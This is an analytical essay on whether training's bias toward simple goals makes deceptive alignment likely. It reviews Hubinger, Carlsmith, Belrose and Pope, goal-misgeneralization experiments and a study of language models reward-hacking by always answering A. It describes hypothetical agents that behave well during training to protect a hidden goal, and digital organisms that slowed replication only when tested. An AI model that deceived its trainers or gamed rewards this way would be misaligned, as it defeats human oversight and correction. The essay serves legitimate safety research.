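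Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a function's output varies between training inputs. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27 is complex by this measure, because the result keeps climbing and dropping back to zero, but a program for it needs only a few symbols. The curves the computer designed for this kind of addition looked like sine waves, which also repeat. ReLU networks probably did poorly on the task because their units make the short rule hard to express, so their failure is not evidence against preferring short programs.

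## Arguments from simplicity about the goals that training produces

If training favors simple functions, it may also favor simple goals. Some AI safety researchers conclude from this that an advanced system could behave well throughout training while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The argument has three premises:

1. Several different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training.
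2. Among solutions that do equally well, training favors the simpler ones.
3. Some unintended goals are simpler to specify than the intended one.

If all three are true, training will tend to produce systems with unintended goals.

### Red doors and long mazes

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first premise with an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. In training, every door is red, so seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two goals lead the agent to different places.

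Their main concern is networks that search through possible plans and pick the one that scores highest on an objective stored inside the network. The programmers choose the reward, but training determines the internal objective, and selects it only through the behaviour that objective produces.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for simplicity to make such networks more likely. A network could get through one long maze by storing every turn. A list of 2,000 turns, each left, right or straight ahead, takes about 3,200 bits. A general path-finding procedure may take fewer bits, and it would also solve other mazes.

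They expect the same preference for simplicity to affect which objective a system learns. Many objectives match the intended one in training but differ from it elsewhere, and some of these are probably simpler than the intended one. They compare this to human evolution, which produced people who care about food and pain rather than about spreading their genes. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but caring about genes would have required an inborn model of DNA.

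The most serious case is called deceptive alignment. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can change its objective only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. An agent that understood this would behave perfectly in training. To do this, it would need an objective that extends beyond the current attempt, some understanding of how training works, and an expectation that training will end.

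### The simplest long-term goal

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumed training so varied that a system can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. This removes the red-door problem, because some of the training mazes would have blue doors.

Three kinds of system could still do equally well. One has the intended goal built in. Another has a goal that refers to something in its knowledge of the world, such as its developers' wishes, and pursues whatever that turns out to be. A third is deceptive: it has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal.

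Hubinger treats each system as a combination of knowledge, a search procedure and a goal. The three systems need about the same knowledge and search procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of the goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 500 bits to write out, a reliable reference to it takes 60, and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, the deceptive system, with its 20-bit goal, is about a trillion (2^40) times as likely as the one with the reference. These figures are only an illustration, but a more complex intended goal would increase the 500 bits without affecting the 20.

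This version assumes that training reaches much the same simple solution whatever route it takes, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view. Hubinger expected deception even if the result depends instead on the order in which a network acquires its abilities, because turning a crude early goal into a long-term one would be a small change and would immediately improve performance in a system that understood training.

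### How much a shorter goal saves

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks what "simpler" means and how much a simpler goal could save. One measure is the length of a program that would reproduce the network's algorithm, though that length depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable in advance", because that makes the second premise true by definition. The third premise would then need separate evidence, since a goal that is short in English need not be probable.

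Carlsmith estimates the saving by supposing that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a goal that doesn't require one of these concepts saves about a millionth of the network's capacity.

Even that probably overstates the saving, because a deceptive system also has to represent the concept of honesty. The goal only has to refer to a concept the network already represents. If there are 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

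Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favors simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simpler algorithms leave parameters free for other uses that increase reward. On that account, 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a solution's probability, a solution that is 50 bits simpler is about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume this kind of selection. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this halving in small networks, but they measured the complexity of a network's whole behavior, not of a goal.

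If training very strongly favored simple goals, it could also produce goals unrelated to the training task. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, for example, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is skeptical of this. One could answer that goals connected with the training task are simpler for a network to adopt, but that would also make the network more likely to adopt the intended goal.

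Such a preference could even remove the reason for deception, because a system cannot protect its original goal by behaving well if training keeps replacing that goal with a simpler one. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive systems can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

### Counting functions and counting programs

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than the length of their descriptions. A great many long-term goals would give a system a reason to deceive, while few goals would make it value the intended behavior for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a deceptive system.

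Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 would get about 0.005% of the others right, yet trained networks do generalize.

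Training can also find solutions that generalize badly. In an image-classification experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on held-out test data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the test data. Networks trained the ordinary way reached 98.5% accuracy on the test data.

Hubinger and other critics of Belrose and Pope reply that one should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. Suppose a program is held in a memory of 20,000 bits and ignores the bits it does not need. Storing the 992 sums takes roughly 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 free, so there are about 2^6,000 ways to fill the memory with the stored answers. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 19,000 free, so there are 2^19,000 ways to fill the memory with that program.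 Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, for the same reason that OR was far more common than XOR among the random programs in the previous section.

The calculation also provides a reply to Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument. They point out that an overfitting network could return a constant on every input outside the training set, which seems simpler than computing the right answers. But the network's program would be longer in total, because it would still have to store the 992 training answers.

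In a reply, Steven Byrnes applies the same counting to goals. A program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies it, and whatever bits happen to be in that part of memory become the goal. Suppose the goal occupies 50 bits, and any setting leads to good behaviour in training because the system understands that behaving well serves its goal. Training then doesn't favour any setting, so a particular intended one comes up once in 2^50 cases. This form of the argument is compatible with networks generalizing well.

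The argument assumes a system that already reasons about its own training and stores its goal separately from the rest of its algorithm. If the system didn't understand its training, a wrong goal would sometimes cause wrong behaviour, which training could correct. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming.

Belrose and Pope think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that a goal is just a way for people to summarize the resulting behaviour. If they are right, the network has no separate goal component whose length training could reduce. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

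The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a line drawn at random across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one randomly picks the line's two ends, 1/2 if one randomly picks a point along a radius as the line's midpoint, and 1/4 if one randomly picks the midpoint from anywhere in the circle.

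In the discussion below that post, one reader argues that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method unless someone built specific information into it. The author replies that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet natural selection makes legs common. Both agree that counting provides some evidence, but the author gives a count more weight the more closely it resembles the way developers train these systems.

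### Penalizing computation

Training might also favor fast programs, which could make deception less likely. A deceptive system has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later, a step that a system with the intended goal can skip.

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which scores a program by adding the base-2 logarithm of its running time to its length in bits. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 120, while a 110-bit program that runs for 256 steps scores 118 and is preferred.

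Doubling the running time adds only one bit to the score. If deception made a program 10% slower, the score would rise by about 0.14 bits, far less than the 40 bits that the deceptive goal saved in the earlier illustration. A strict limit on computation could matter more, particularly if the network had barely enough layers for the task.

A preference for speed has drawbacks too. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". The penalty should make training less likely to produce a network that searches, but a network that does search may be more likely to pursue an easy substitute for the intended goal, because working out how to achieve the intended goal takes time. Lookup tables are also fast, and Hubinger says in the talk that most attempts to design a prior against deception end up favoring something like them.

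Hubinger also expects developers to move away from favoring speed because it harms generalization. The evidence is an experiment with translation models, in which the models just large enough to fit the training data had the highest test loss, and larger ones did better. But adding parameters increases both a network's size and its computation, so the experiment is equally strong evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits the data. It can't show that favoring speed in particular harms generalization.

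### Which goal agents acquire

Experiments with simple agents can show which goal training produces when several goals would earn the same reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 grid mazes. Each maze contained only one object, so seeking red things, crosses, or any object would earn the same reward.

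The 12 possible training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in succession, with 3 million steps of training per object. They then tested all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

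The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to every object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs they had left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did.

In the 2022 talk, Hubinger had described the opposite result. Networks trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another always learned to use colour, which Hubinger attributed to colour being simpler and easier for gradient descent. The tasks differ, so both results may be right. But detecting a colour takes only one pixel, while detecting a shape takes several, so one might have expected networks to learn colour in the mazes too. It is hard to tell in advance which goal is simpler for a given network.

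Reversing the order of training could also considerably change an agent's final preferences. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second object's new feature less. These results are evidence against the idea that training converges on the simplest goal regardless of the path it takes, at least for small networks and short training. The experiment did not test deceptive alignment, since nothing suggests that these agents understood their training.

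*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in language models. The correct answer to the training questions was always A, so choosing the right answer and choosing the first position worked equally well. The models learned to choose by position, even though every training answer was correct. Further training without this pattern reversed the change, but unevenly. "Choose A" is a shorter rule than solving each problem, so this result fits the simplicity argument better.

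A little more variety in training can determine which goal an agent learns. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to go right instead. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

Rarer exceptions may have too little effect on average reward for training to correct a wrong goal. If only one training situation in 1,000 distinguishes the wrong goal from the right one, and each situation offers the same maximum reward, an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses at most 0.1% of the total. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest shortfall in any situation instead of maximizing their average reward. An idealized version of this training is guaranteed in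 theory to prevent the problem, but the available methods only reduced it in some experiments.

### What carries over from evolved programs

Experiments on evolved programs measured the simplicity of a program's text or behaviour, whereas the argument about deceptive alignment concerns the simplicity of a goal. A deceptive system could have a simple goal but complicated behaviour, since it acts one way in training and another way afterwards. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, which would make such a switch less likely.

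A defender of the argument could reply that short programs can behave in complicated ways, and that the switch might follow from reasoning abilities the system needs anyway. Current measures of simplicity can't easily settle this. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that most are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish one network architecture from another.

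The more closely competing solutions match in training, the weaker a preference for simplicity can be and still decide between them. The tie-breaking size rule, for example, had little effect on evolved programs where ties were rare. Hubinger assumes that the deceptive and intended systems both behave perfectly, so they tie exactly. Even a weak preference could then decide the outcome, unless the order of training did. A weak preference might not be enough if the deceptive system occasionally made a mistake that reduced its reward.

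The third premise has the most support from evolved programs. In automated bug repair, very short exploits often passed the tests when a correct program would have been much longer. Better tests can rule out such exploits, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that ruling out every simpler objective becomes exponentially harder as the intended one gets more complex. An objective of 100 bits has about 10^30 shorter alternatives. But one training situation can rule out many of them at once. If each new situation eliminated half of those left, about 100 situations would be enough.

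This reasoning doesn't cover alternatives to the intended objective that differ from it only in situations that never occur in training. A deceptive system is assumed to be one of these alternatives. The closest case among evolved programs is Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which replicated slowly only during tests and probably needed extra code to do so.

Neural networks also differ from evolved programs in ways that weaken the comparison. A network's size is usually fixed, so a shorter goal can have an advantage only through the architecture, the training method or other uses for the weights it leaves spare. Gradient descent changes existing weights in small steps, whereas crossover can replace a large part of a program at once. What a network has already learned may therefore have more influence on its eventual goal, as it did for Brown and Young's agents.

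Genetic programming usually starts from random programs, so evolution has to build every useful concept from simple parts. A pretrained language model already represents concepts such as honesty, so a goal that refers to honesty may need few additional bits. Pretraining may also make deception easier to learn, because the training text describes how developers train AI systems. Programs written by language models are a closer comparison to a pretrained model's goals than programs evolved from random ones. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, length did not determine which programs the model found, and familiarity may have been part of the reason. If goals work similarly, training could favor goals that are common in the training text over shorter but less familiar ones.
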